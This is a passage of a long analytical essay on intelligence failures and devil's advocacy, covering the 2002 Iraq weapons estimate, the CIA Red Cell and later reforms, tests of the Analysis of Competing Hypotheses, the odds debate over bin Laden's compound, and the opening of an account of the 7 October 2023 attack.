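In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its searchers found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The agencies had not used any of their formal methods for challenging such an assumption, including the devil's advocates and rival teams they had argued about in the 1970s.

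### What the agencies judged

The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on a war. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the officers in charge took much of their wording from existing papers. Analysts from the agencies met for one day, on 25 September, to argue over the draft. Nobody sent it to outside experts, and the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee that they would have been "an amen chorus".

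The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, contradicted almost everything except the judgement on missiles.

| Subject | The estimate | The Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and will probably have a weapon this decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 | No evidence of an attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons and mobile plants, and most of the programme is larger and more advanced than before 1991 | No evidence of stocks or mobile plants |
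| Chemical | Iraq has resumed production and probably holds between 100 and 500 metric tons of agent | No substantial stocks, and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the United Nations range limit | Correct |

The analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used poison gas in its war with Iran and had lied to the UN inspectors who came after the Gulf War of 1991. Those inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. But they left in 1998, and after that the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons, so most of what the analysts knew was old.

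### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN resolutions forbade Iraq to import such tubes because they can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb.

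On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The judgement came largely from one analyst, who had a background in the enrichment industry. A day later the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. Iraqi agents were also haggling over the price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary army purchase than a secret nuclear one. But the department hadn't yet found another use that fitted the tubes exactly.

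Within a month, the Department of Energy had identified another use for the tubes. Iraq made 81-mm artillery rockets from tubes like these, and had 66,737 of them in stock in 1996. In August 2001 the department compared the two uses in an eight-page paper. Centrifuge rotors made of this alloy would perform about half as well as the ones Iraq had pursued before 1991, so Iraq would need twice as many rotors and other parts. The tube walls were more than three times too thick for a centrifuge, and the coating Iraq had asked for was unsuitable. The department called use in a centrifuge "credible but unlikely".

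The CIA's analysts replied that the tubes matched a centrifuge the German scientist Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. They also argued that Iraq was demanding far more precision than a rocket needs. The Senate committee checked the first claim and found that the tubes' inner diameter was close to that of one of Zippe's designs, but their walls were over three times as thick as in any of his designs and the tubes were more than twice as long.

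The claim about precision relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the agencies' authority on conventional ground weapons. Its analyst had read nothing by the Department of Energy and did not know the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, which used the same alloy and dimensions. But Iraq did ask for unusual precision, and the explanation emerged only after the war. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) reports in *Why Intelligence Fails* that Iraqi engineers were compensating for other faults in the rocket, because fixing those faults directly would have meant quarrelling with the crony of Saddam's who ran the project.

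The CIA arranged tests and an outside review, but in ways that left little chance of changing its view. It tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy. One of its analysts told the committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." On 16 September 2002 it gave a stack of its own papers to contractors, who consulted no other agency and reported a day later that the tubes suited centrifuges and not rockets. Their report contributed to a CIA paper from which the estimate's drafters took the majority view on the tubes.

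The estimate included dissents. The Department of Energy maintained that the tubes were probably for rockets, but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the majority's view on both points. It said Iraq might be rebuilding the programme but considered the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". Jervis finds Energy's position odd because the department had discarded the main evidence for rebuilding, and he notes that nobody asked what it was relying on instead. He suspects that its analysts believed reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa, because a technical failure had kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports.

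The analysts who doubted the CIA's view of the tubes had the better evidence and had put it in writing, but the CIA largely controlled what reached the president. Between July 2001 and July 2002 it produced at least nine more papers on the tubes. Most were for senior readers only, so the analysts who disagreed could not see them. George Tenet, who ran both the CIA and the intelligence community, testified that he first learned of the dispute in mid-September 2002, about 17 months after it began.

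### Curveball

The judgement that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants depended mainly on one informant, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence handled him and told the Americans, wrongly, that he spoke no English and was anti-American. The only American who met him came away sceptical. The Defense Intelligence Agency translated what the Germans sent and forwarded it, so American analysts were reading summaries of summaries.

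Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball. The CIA's clandestine service had the most experience in spotting fabricators, but he was not its source, and it did not start examining him until late 2002. According to Jervis, some of its officers thought the analysts were best placed to validate him, by seeing whether his information fitted the rest of their intelligence.

American specialists expected biological weapons programmes to move away from large fixed plants, and Iraqi officials had once admitted considering production in trucks, though they said they had rejected the idea. The analysts believed Curveball because his account matched what they expected, and the account then made them more confident that their expectations were right. When overhead photographs contradicted one of his crucial claims, they attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

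Curveball turned out to be a fabricator. Some of the material that seemed to corroborate his claims came from another informant, whom the agencies already knew to be a fabricator. Richard Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, a review by former senior intelligence officers, identified another cause of false confidence. Clandestine reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they were hearing from several people. Reports from one person have a ρ of 1, so their effective number is one, however many there are.

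### Layering

The Senate committee called building a judgement mainly on earlier judgements, with little new intelligence, "layering". This is often legitimate, but it goes wrong when the analyst doesn't carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier judgements.

The chemical estimate was built this way:

1. Analysts took the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck at a site as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
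2. From the trucks they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. From the movements they inferred that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of a stock of up to 500 tons within the past year.

Paul Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that such a truck might be there to decontaminate people and equipment, or in case of fire.

Suppose analysts are 70% sure that the trucks indicate weapons activity, 70% sure that, if so, Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and 70% sure that, if it was, it had also resumed production. The probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. But an analyst who treats the second judgement as fact will still write that Iraq has "probably" resumed production, and a reader will take this to mean 70%. Other evidence could have justified the higher figure, but the committee found very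 little that was direct or credible.

The biological estimate relied on fewer inferences but even weaker evidence. Curveball's stories supported the judgement about mobile plants, which was the main basis for the claim that most of the programme was larger and more advanced than before 1991. His reports also led the chemical analysts to raise their own estimates and state them with more certainty. Readers might have taken the agreement between the chemical and biological assessments as confirmation, but part of that agreement arose because both relied on Curveball's fabrications.

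### Two inquiries

In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the agencies had suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. It called this groupthink and cited Janis.

Its best evidence concerns how people treated information that didn't fit. Intelligence collectors were told to find out where the weapons were and how many there were, on the assumption that they existed. Analysts and collectors valued informants who reported weapons, and assumed that those who denied there were any were lying or ignorant. Analysts argued that Iraq would buy through front companies only if it had something to hide. Yet Iraq routinely bought harmless goods the same way, partly because the UN's procedure was slow and partly because Iraqi officials could take a cut.

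The committee found no attempt to use red teams, devil's advocates or other alternative analysis, which Congress later made compulsory. It inferred that the presumption was too strong for anyone to see a need for them. It dismissed the contractors' one-day review of the tubes as "collective rationalization", one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. It also faulted managers for not making analysts defend their assumptions, and thought this was partly because the managers shared them. Government Executive's *Managing Information* quotes the secrecy expert Steven Aftergood, who suggested that separate estimates from each agency would have aired the disagreements better than a joint one. His proposal, which resembles competitive analysis, would have helped with the tubes but less with the general premise, which every agency accepted in some form.

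A presidential commission described much the same errors in 2005, but put more of the blame on poor collection and careless technique. In *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, the commission accepted that the analysts' starting hypothesis was reasonable, but said that it "hardened into a presumption", after which they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commission gave the tubes as an example. Analysts had asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, when they should have asked which use the tubes suited better. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story, and so treated even contrary evidence as support for their theory.

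The commission thought the analysts should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. It didn't expect them to have discovered the truth, which only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew in full.

### Jervis's objection to groupthink

Jervis, who had studied an earlier failure for the CIA, thinks groupthink is the wrong diagnosis. Janis described groupthink in close-knit groups, but many of the people working on Iraq worked in relative isolation, and others worked in large groups whose membership kept changing. The agencies also fought bitterly over the tubes, and Air Force intelligence openly disputed the claim that Iraq was building small drones to deliver biological agents, so people were not keeping quiet to preserve harmony.

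In his view, analysts believed Iraq had the weapons because that was the most plausible reading of the evidence they had. Saddam had wanted such weapons, had built and used some of them, and still had the money and the technicians. He also obstructed inspectors even though this did him great harm, and it was hard to think of a reason for that unless he was hiding something. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed it too. Nobody, in or out of government, proposed anything close to the explanation investigators later reached, that Saddam wanted to appear armed to deter Iran and keep control at home.

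Jervis illustrates how much the background mattered with intercepted orders for Iraqi bases to remove all traces of forbidden weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, played the intercepts to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Americans took the orders as evidence of concealment, but Iraq could equally have been trying to show that it had complied. Nobody would have inferred a hidden arsenal if the orders had come from Canada. Even the dissenters relied on plausibility, as when the State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger because they thought it would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught.

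Jervis is right that this was not groupthink in Janis's sense. The committee listed pressure to conform among the symptoms it saw, but most of its examples are of people who sincerely believed the premise. Jervis describes a shared blind spot, and the agreement of foreign services fits that description. Their agreement is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because although they had some information of their own, they knew the same history of Iraqi deception, and one of them had passed Curveball's reports to the Americans. American and Israeli analysts had agreed in much the same way in October 1973.

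Jervis himself acknowledges that plausibility is also not a complete defence. Analysts can legitimately start from what they already believe about a country. His main criticism is that these analysts did not realise how much their conclusions depended on those beliefs, and so did not tell their readers. The politicians thought they were getting new evidence from inside Iraq, when much of what they got was based on Saddam's past record.

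### Whether officials pressed the analysts

The Senate committee and the commission both reported that they had found no evidence of political pressure changing the judgements about weapons. Three Democratic senators on the committee added a dissenting view. They argued that officials had put pressure on analysts by declaring before the estimate that Iraq had the weapons, and by repeatedly asking them to revise their work. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) gives five signs of pressure:

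- Vice President Dick Cheney repeatedly visited CIA headquarters.
- Officials demanded the raw intelligence.
- The agencies wrote the estimate unusually fast.
- It contained unusually many dissents.
- Political appointees in the Defense Department set up an intelligence operation of their own.

The haste and the dissents are poor evidence. The agencies hurried because Congress wanted the estimate, and the dissents show that some agencies felt free to disagree. The visits and the rival operation are more troubling.

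Jervis compares this case with others where the pressure was different, and the comparisons make it unlikely that pressure created the belief in the weapons. Foreign services reached the same conclusion without visits from Cheney. The CIA's alarm about the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure. Officials pressed at least as hard for a finding that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, but the agencies refused to make it. The dissents came from intelligence staffs in the State and Defense Departments, which were closer to policy than the CIA was.

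The inquiries are less convincing on whether pressure made the analysts too certain, and Jervis grants that it probably did. They relied heavily on asking analysts whether anyone had influenced them, and few professionals would say yes. When a committee interviewer told Richard Kerr that the staff could not find anyone who had felt pushed, he replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

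Pressure seems to have mattered most after the estimate. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found nothing at a suspected biological weapons site named in the estimate. They also concluded that the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq had said. The CIA answered that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, and the agencies did not reassess. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking hard at the evidence once they saw that the decision to go to war had been made. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball in Powell's speech, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

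### What a devil's advocate could have shown

In September 2002 a devil's advocate could have weakened the draft using existing sources. He could have compared the Department of Energy's paper of August 2001 with the CIA's and asked the Army's analyst whether he had looked up the Italian rocket. He could have asked how many people had reported the mobile plants and who had met those people, and traced the estimate of 500 tons of chemical agent back to a truck. He could also have cited Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis is puzzled that analysts gave Kamel so little attention.

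Some of this would have required unusual access. The CIA had not told most analysts at other agencies what it knew about the reliability of the sources on biological weapons, so a critic from one of those agencies might have read the same reports as everyone else and found them convincing.

These questions would have removed much of the support for the estimate without showing that it was false. An analyst might think, before hearing of the tubes, that Iraq is as likely as not to be rebuilding its nuclear programme. If he believes Iraq would be ten times as likely to order such tubes with a programme as without one, the order raises his confidence to 10/11, or 91%. When he learns about the rockets, he realises that Iraq would want the tubes whether or not it had a nuclear programme. The order is then no longer evidence of a programme, so his confidence returns to 50%, and he would need evidence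 that there is no programme to go lower.

The lack of clear reports of weapons was only weak evidence that Iraq had none, because the agencies had nobody in the country. The analysts mistakenly treated it as a sign of Iraq's skill at deception. Team B had made a similar mistake about a Soviet submarine-tracking system that nobody could find.

Jervis thinks that better analysis would have reached the same conclusion with less certainty. He writes that the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit, where a claim need only be more likely than not, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. That seems fair for old chemical and biological weapons, since Iraq had never accounted for all of them. His judgment is too generous on the nuclear programme, where the State Department was right to find the evidence inadequate. The claims about 500 tons and a biological programme larger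 than before 1991 had so little evidence that the estimate should have left them out.

By March 2003 confidence should have fallen further, because inspectors were now in the country and had not found a nuclear programme. The British inquiry reported that they had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain gave them. If they had an even chance of finding a programme that existed, their failure to find one halves the odds that there was one, and the analyst's probability falls from 50% to 33%. A devil's advocate with the right to reopen a finished estimate could have made this argument in a page.

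A devil's advocate would have had a hard time arguing that Iraq had disarmed, because he would have had to explain why Saddam was risking his rule and his life to protect weapons he did not have. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed the true explanation. For this estimate, checking each step in the argument would have been more useful than arguing for the opposite conclusion.

A different estimate might not have prevented the war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, cites an account that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote it. Jervis also thinks Bush would have gone ahead. But he believes that Powell, many Democrats in Congress and many Labour members of the British Parliament overcame their reluctance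 only because they thought the weapons were real.

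## The CIA Red Cell and required alternative analysis

When the American intelligence agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq, the CIA already had a unit devoted to unorthodox analysis, the Red Cell. CIA director George Tenet had created it a year earlier, within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the Senate committee found no sign that anyone had used a red team on the estimate. In 2004 Congress required alternative analysis by law, so that it would no longer depend on one director's support.

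### A unit without experts

Tenet wanted a group that would "tell me things that others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' announcement of Zenko's book on red teams. The CIA's inspector general later found only one example of alternative analysis that the agency's counterterrorism assessments group had produced before the attacks. Members of the group said they "did not have the luxury".

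The first Red Cell had six or seven members, none of them an expert on terrorism. Zenko said at his book launch, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, that this was deliberate, because experts know their subject in great detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. Only one member specialised in the Middle East, according to an article by Zenko reproduced on the blog Isegoria. The group included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer with experience of handling spies, and an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. They looked for new ways to put together reports the agency already had.

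The Red Cell wrote three-page memos. One of them, "The View from Usama's Cave", speculated about what bin Laden was thinking. A special stamp identified the papers as the Red Cell's. The CIA later tried to time them to the president's schedule, because a provocative memo goes unread if nobody is worrying about its subject that week.

Israel's devil's advocate department usually starts from an assessment that analysts have written and argues against it, and its staff are experienced officers whom those analysts respect. The Red Cell instead started from a question and used outsiders to the subject, which is closer to what Richard Shryock had wanted in 1974. The drawback of this freedom was that when a memo didn't contradict a specific assessment, no specific analyst had anything to answer. Philip Mudd, a senior manager of counterterrorism analysis, did not object to the memos but always asked,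 "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" A CIA officer had asked nearly the same thing about devil's advocates three decades earlier.

Carmen Medina, another senior analyst, thought the early Red Cell was "way too masculine and way too white", and therefore likely to miss how things looked from the developing world. Choosing people who know little about terrorism protects against the assumptions of terrorism experts, but not against those shared by Americans in government service, which may matter more when the task is to imagine an enemy's reasoning.

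Richard Haass, then the Council's president, suggested at the launch that the label weakened the unit, because readers could dismiss its papers as the work of official contrarians. Zenko agreed that people had come to expect the Red Cell to think differently and had grown used to it. But without the label, a minister might mistake a speculative paper for the agency's real opinion, as George Carver had feared.

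### Why it did not change the Iraq estimate

Timing is part of the answer. Mark Henshaw, a former member, says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that the unit looked only at terrorism for about its first year. Tenet then expanded its work to everything the agency covered, including nuclear proliferation. That would have been around September 2002, when drafters had less than three weeks to finish the estimate.

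The unit also had no assigned role in drafting estimates. Until the early 1970s, a Board of National Estimates questioned every draft, and one or more of its members acted in effect as devil's advocate, according to a CIA study quoted in *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. The Red Cell did not inherit that role, and no one had to show it drafts or reply to what it wrote.

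An earlier start might have produced one useful memo, on how Saddam Hussein would behave if he had disarmed and wanted to hide it. Nobody else had proposed that possibility, and the Red Cell specialised in inventing unlikely hypotheses. It was less suited to finding errors in the evidence. A generalist rereading summaries of Curveball's reports could not have known that he was a fabricator, and resolving the dispute over the aluminium tubes required someone who understood rockets.

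### What the law requires

The Senate committee published its findings on Iraq on 9 July 2004, and John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, responded at a news conference the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, he said that every National Intelligence Estimate now went through a "devil's advocate" analysis before publication and that the agency was assembling a panel of outside experts to challenge its assessments. The 1975 proposal to William Colby had reserved devil's advocates mainly for the most important or controversial estimates. Requiring one for every estimate prevents managers from exempting those they are surest of, but it also makes the objections routine. The requirement was only a management practice, so a later director could drop it.

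In December Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. Three of its sections deal with challenging intelligence analysis, and Congress has since added to them.

| Duty | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1017 (2004) | A process for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative, or "red-team", analysis where appropriate | A person or body the director appoints |
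| Section 1019 (2004) | Regular detailed reviews of finished intelligence | An appointee who takes no part in producing it |
| Section 1020 (2004) | Someone to whom analysts in the director's office can bring complaints of bias or political pressure | The same person, who may open an inquiry |
| Training (2022) | Yearly instruction in the analytic standards and in how to report breaches | Agency heads, who certify to Congress that their analysts have completed it |
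| Survey (2025) | A yearly survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis | The appointee under section 1019 |

The reviews under section 1019 are the most specific of these. According to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, the reviewer should ask whether a product used all the available sources, described their reliability properly, expressed its uncertainties, separated intelligence from the analysts' assumptions, and included alternative analyses "where appropriate". These questions correspond closely to what went wrong over Iraq. A reviewer who applied them to the 2002 estimate would have had to ask who Curveball was, and how analysts had inferred a stock of 500 tons from a sighting of tanker trucks. The standards themselves are set out separately in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and include the analysis of alternatives.

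These duties were still in force in May 2026, but Congress had reduced its oversight of them. Until December 2025, the director had to brief the intelligence committees every year on the reviews' findings. Amendments that month, recorded in the U.S. Code, ended that requirement and added the survey. The committees still receive an annual report on complaints to the agencies' analytic ombudsmen, which includes a list of the products that drew complaints to the director's office, but that provision expires in December 2027.

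The survey could reveal that analysts had doubts and kept quiet, which a review of documents cannot. It is unlikely to reveal a shared blind spot, because analysts who sincerely hold a false premise will report that their work was objective. The reviews might be more likely to find one if the reviewer learned the subject elsewhere. However, the statute's list covers how analysts support and present a judgement, so an estimate could meet every item and still be wrong.

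Thomas Fingar, who led the implementation of the reforms, is sceptical about the reasoning behind the act. In *IRTPA Transforming Analysis* he says the act was partly shaped by the story that bad intelligence had caused bad policy, which made fixing the agencies look like a "silver-bullet solution". Israel's reforms after 1973 drew on a similar story, but with more justification. Golda Meir's government had been waiting for a warning, whereas in 2002 much of the campaign for war came before the estimate.

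Britain relied on new posts and guidance instead of statutory duties. After Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons, also published in July 2004, the government appointed a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to improve training and methods across departments. The Ministry of Defence responded to Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the war with *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages people planning military operations to challenge one another's assumptions. Such guidance is easy to revise, but nobody outside the government has to certify that officials follow it.

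### Testing the techniques

American agencies call their methods for disciplining judgement "structured analytic techniques". These include devil's advocacy and the best-studied technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. He removes evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, then adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation whose total is closest to zero.

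The removal step is sensible, and would have set aside Iraq's order for aluminium tubes, which fitted both centrifuges and rockets. The scoring is much harder to defend because it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis, which by Bayes' rule counts just as evidence against it does. If one explanation gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, ACH prefers the second, despite four pieces of strong support for the first. The table also treats its rows as independent, so three reports from one informant would count three times unless the analyst noticed.

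Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that an official American handbook of 2009 called ACH "highly effective" without citing evidence, and that a British defence handbook of 2013 also features it prominently. They report an experiment with fifty British intelligence analysts. Half had just received ACH training and had to use it, while the other half worked as they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common twelve traits were in it. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

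| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation of ratings of each trait's usefulness with its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups did better than random numbers, which would have given an average error of 33 points, but ACH did not help. Its users had slightly larger errors, though with so few participants the difference could have been due to chance. They were also less likely to take account of the sizes of the tribes. ACH made them much better at recognising which traits were informative, which its removal step requires, but this had almost no relation to the accuracy of their final probabilities.

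These analysts were mostly young, with an average of 14 months' experience. Real evidence also does not arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed this by using evidence from sources of varying reliability. Their 227 participants judged two hypotheses, and those using ACH again showed no advantage. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts.

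Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review was more favourable and rated the evidence for ACH as highly credible. But most of the studies then available were small, and almost none of the published ones measured numerically whether people reached accurate answers. The controlled experiments are better evidence on whether ACH improves probability judgements, and they indicate that it does not. They do not test every reason for using ACH, however. A manager may want the table because it shows how an analyst reached a conclusion, which can be useful even if the conclusion is no better.

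Simple arithmetic reduced error more than the technique did. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging all fifty analysts' answers cut it to 9. Some of this is mechanical, because averaging random numbers also brings them closer to the middle. But averaging more analysts' answers also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three analysts.

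### Bin Laden's compound

In 2011 President Obama had to decide how to act on conflicting estimates. The CIA had followed a man it believed to be Osama bin Laden's former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The courier had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before", which might mean he had returned to al-Qaeda. A man walked around inside the compound for an hour or two every day, but nobody could identify him. The compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

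The agencies reviewed the bin Laden case about forty times. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, often ended his meetings by asking each person at the table how sure they were (Kompas, 2011). *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects estimates from published accounts of a White House discussion in March. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. The lowest estimate, reported as 30% or 40%, came from a red team told to interpret the evidence sceptically.

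Some of the doubt was authentic. Robert Cardillo, a veteran analyst, questioned each new clue so persistently that he was nicknamed "Debbie Downer", according to the Sun Journal, which attributes his scepticism to the Iraq failure. Morell had worked on Iraq's weapons and was wary of drawing large conclusions from partial evidence. He said that he and his colleagues were "all looking at the same things" but disagreed because they had different pasts. Others remembered an informant who had promised to lead the CIA to bin Laden's deputy but instead blew himself up at a base in Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees.

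The president heard people's doubts, but no one helped him combine them. He complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have done better. If one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%, and you draw from one without knowing which, your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. Similarly, someone who finds several estimates equally credible should act on their average. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, so by treating the odds as fifty-fifty, Obama in effect gave the low estimates extra weight.

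John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this reading. Kay thinks that when Obama said fifty-fifty, he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability. That may well be what Obama meant. But he still had to choose between acting and waiting, and that choice committed him to treating the chance of success as either high enough or too low, whether or not he put a number on it.

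However, a plain average can mislead, most often because the estimators know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts would be more worried than either analyst. By Bayes' rule, the imports multiplied the odds of an attack by about 8.1 and the exercises by about 12.7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds from 1:19 to about 5.4:1, a probability of 84%.

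The main participants in the Abbottabad debate had probably seen the same evidence, so they could all have made the same mistake. If everyone had misunderstood the courier's phone call, every estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there would have been too high, and so would their average.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the red team's figure less weight than the others because the team was told to be sceptical. Counting it half as much raises the average from 69% to 73%, and leaving it out raises it to 78%. But the red team's work should not be ignored altogether, because its arguments might have exposed a weak link, in which case the other analysts should have lowered their own estimates. It was also mildly encouraging if people told to be sceptical could not honestly get below 40%. Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, also put the chance at about 40%.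 When someone objected that this was low, he answered that it was "38 percent better than we have ever had before" (Emptywheel (2011), quoting the journalist Bob Woodward).

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose giving the president one combined probability and telling him how much it might change if he waited. Suppose the estimate is 70%, and waiting a month would bring a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The expected estimate is still 70% (0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.50 × 70%), but waiting could be very valuable. If analysts have instead exhausted their sources and expect to end the month between 60% and 80%, waiting gains little and gives bin Laden more time to notice that someone is watching. By April 2011 the second case was probably closer to the truth.

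The options also differed in how much they depended on the estimate. Bombing the compound would have endangered the neighbours. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* explains that a drone strike might have killed whoever was inside without establishing who he was, whereas a raid would identify him. Obama chose the raid, and in May American forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

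Finding bin Laden there was only modest evidence for the 95% estimate over the 40% one. An event rated at 40% should still happen two times in five, and the outcome favours the higher estimate by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. It would take a long series of such forecasts to tell whether the team leader was a better judge than the sceptics or only more confident.

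## The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, broke through Israel's border barrier and attacked the towns, kibbutzim and army bases behind it. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The attack came fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, and Israel still had the devil's advocate department it had set up after that war. In September the department's head had disputed the official view of Hamas four times, twice in writing, apparently without effect.

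Few cases test a standing devil's advocate so directly, but much of the evidence comes from leaks, interviews and the army's summaries of its own inquiries. Many of the key documents are public only in extracts. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), written for an American defence research institute, reconstructs the failure largely from press reports.

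### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Israel's leaders believed Hamas had neither the will nor the ability to launch a large attack. They thought governing Gaza had given it something to lose. Qatar was sending it money with Israel's approval, and thousands of Gazans earned wages in Israel. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that the army also thought Hamas had suffered badly in the 11-day war of May 2021. When Israel later fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, Hamas mostly stayed out. Some of this was deception, since Hamas knew what Israel believed and encouraged it.

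As for Hamas's ability to attack, the border had a barrier costing more than a billion dollars, with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. The General Staff regarded Hamas's rockets as the main danger. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, the most extreme scenario the army's Southern Command prepared for was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points.

Nearly everyone in authority shared these beliefs. In December 2021 Herzi Halevi, soon to be chief of staff, told a planning meeting that Hamas had moved towards "an arrangement and calm". Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, told party leaders in June 2023 that Hamas was deterred. Ten days before the attack, Netanyahu, his defence minister, Halevi and the head of the Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation. A former lieutenant colonel in Aman, Israel's military intelligence, writes in JNS's *I was caught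 by surprise on Oct. 7* that Aman, the Shin Bet and the Mossad all misunderstood Hamas's strategy.

The reforms after 1973 should have made this less likely, but Hanauer and Connell found that the Mossad and the Shin Bet produced little analysis of threats from Gaza. A former senior officer quoted in Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) explains that the regional commands studied their own sectors at the tactical level, while Aman's headquarters gave leaders the strategic picture. This division of labour tended to separate the people judging what Hamas wanted from the people watching it train.

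### Jericho Wall

In 2018 Israeli intelligence first uncovered a Hamas plan for a mass attack. In the spring of 2022 Aman obtained a much more detailed version, about 40 pages long, and gave it the code name Jericho Wall. Under this plan, Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then storm kibbutzim and bases. The attack of 7 October followed the plan closely.

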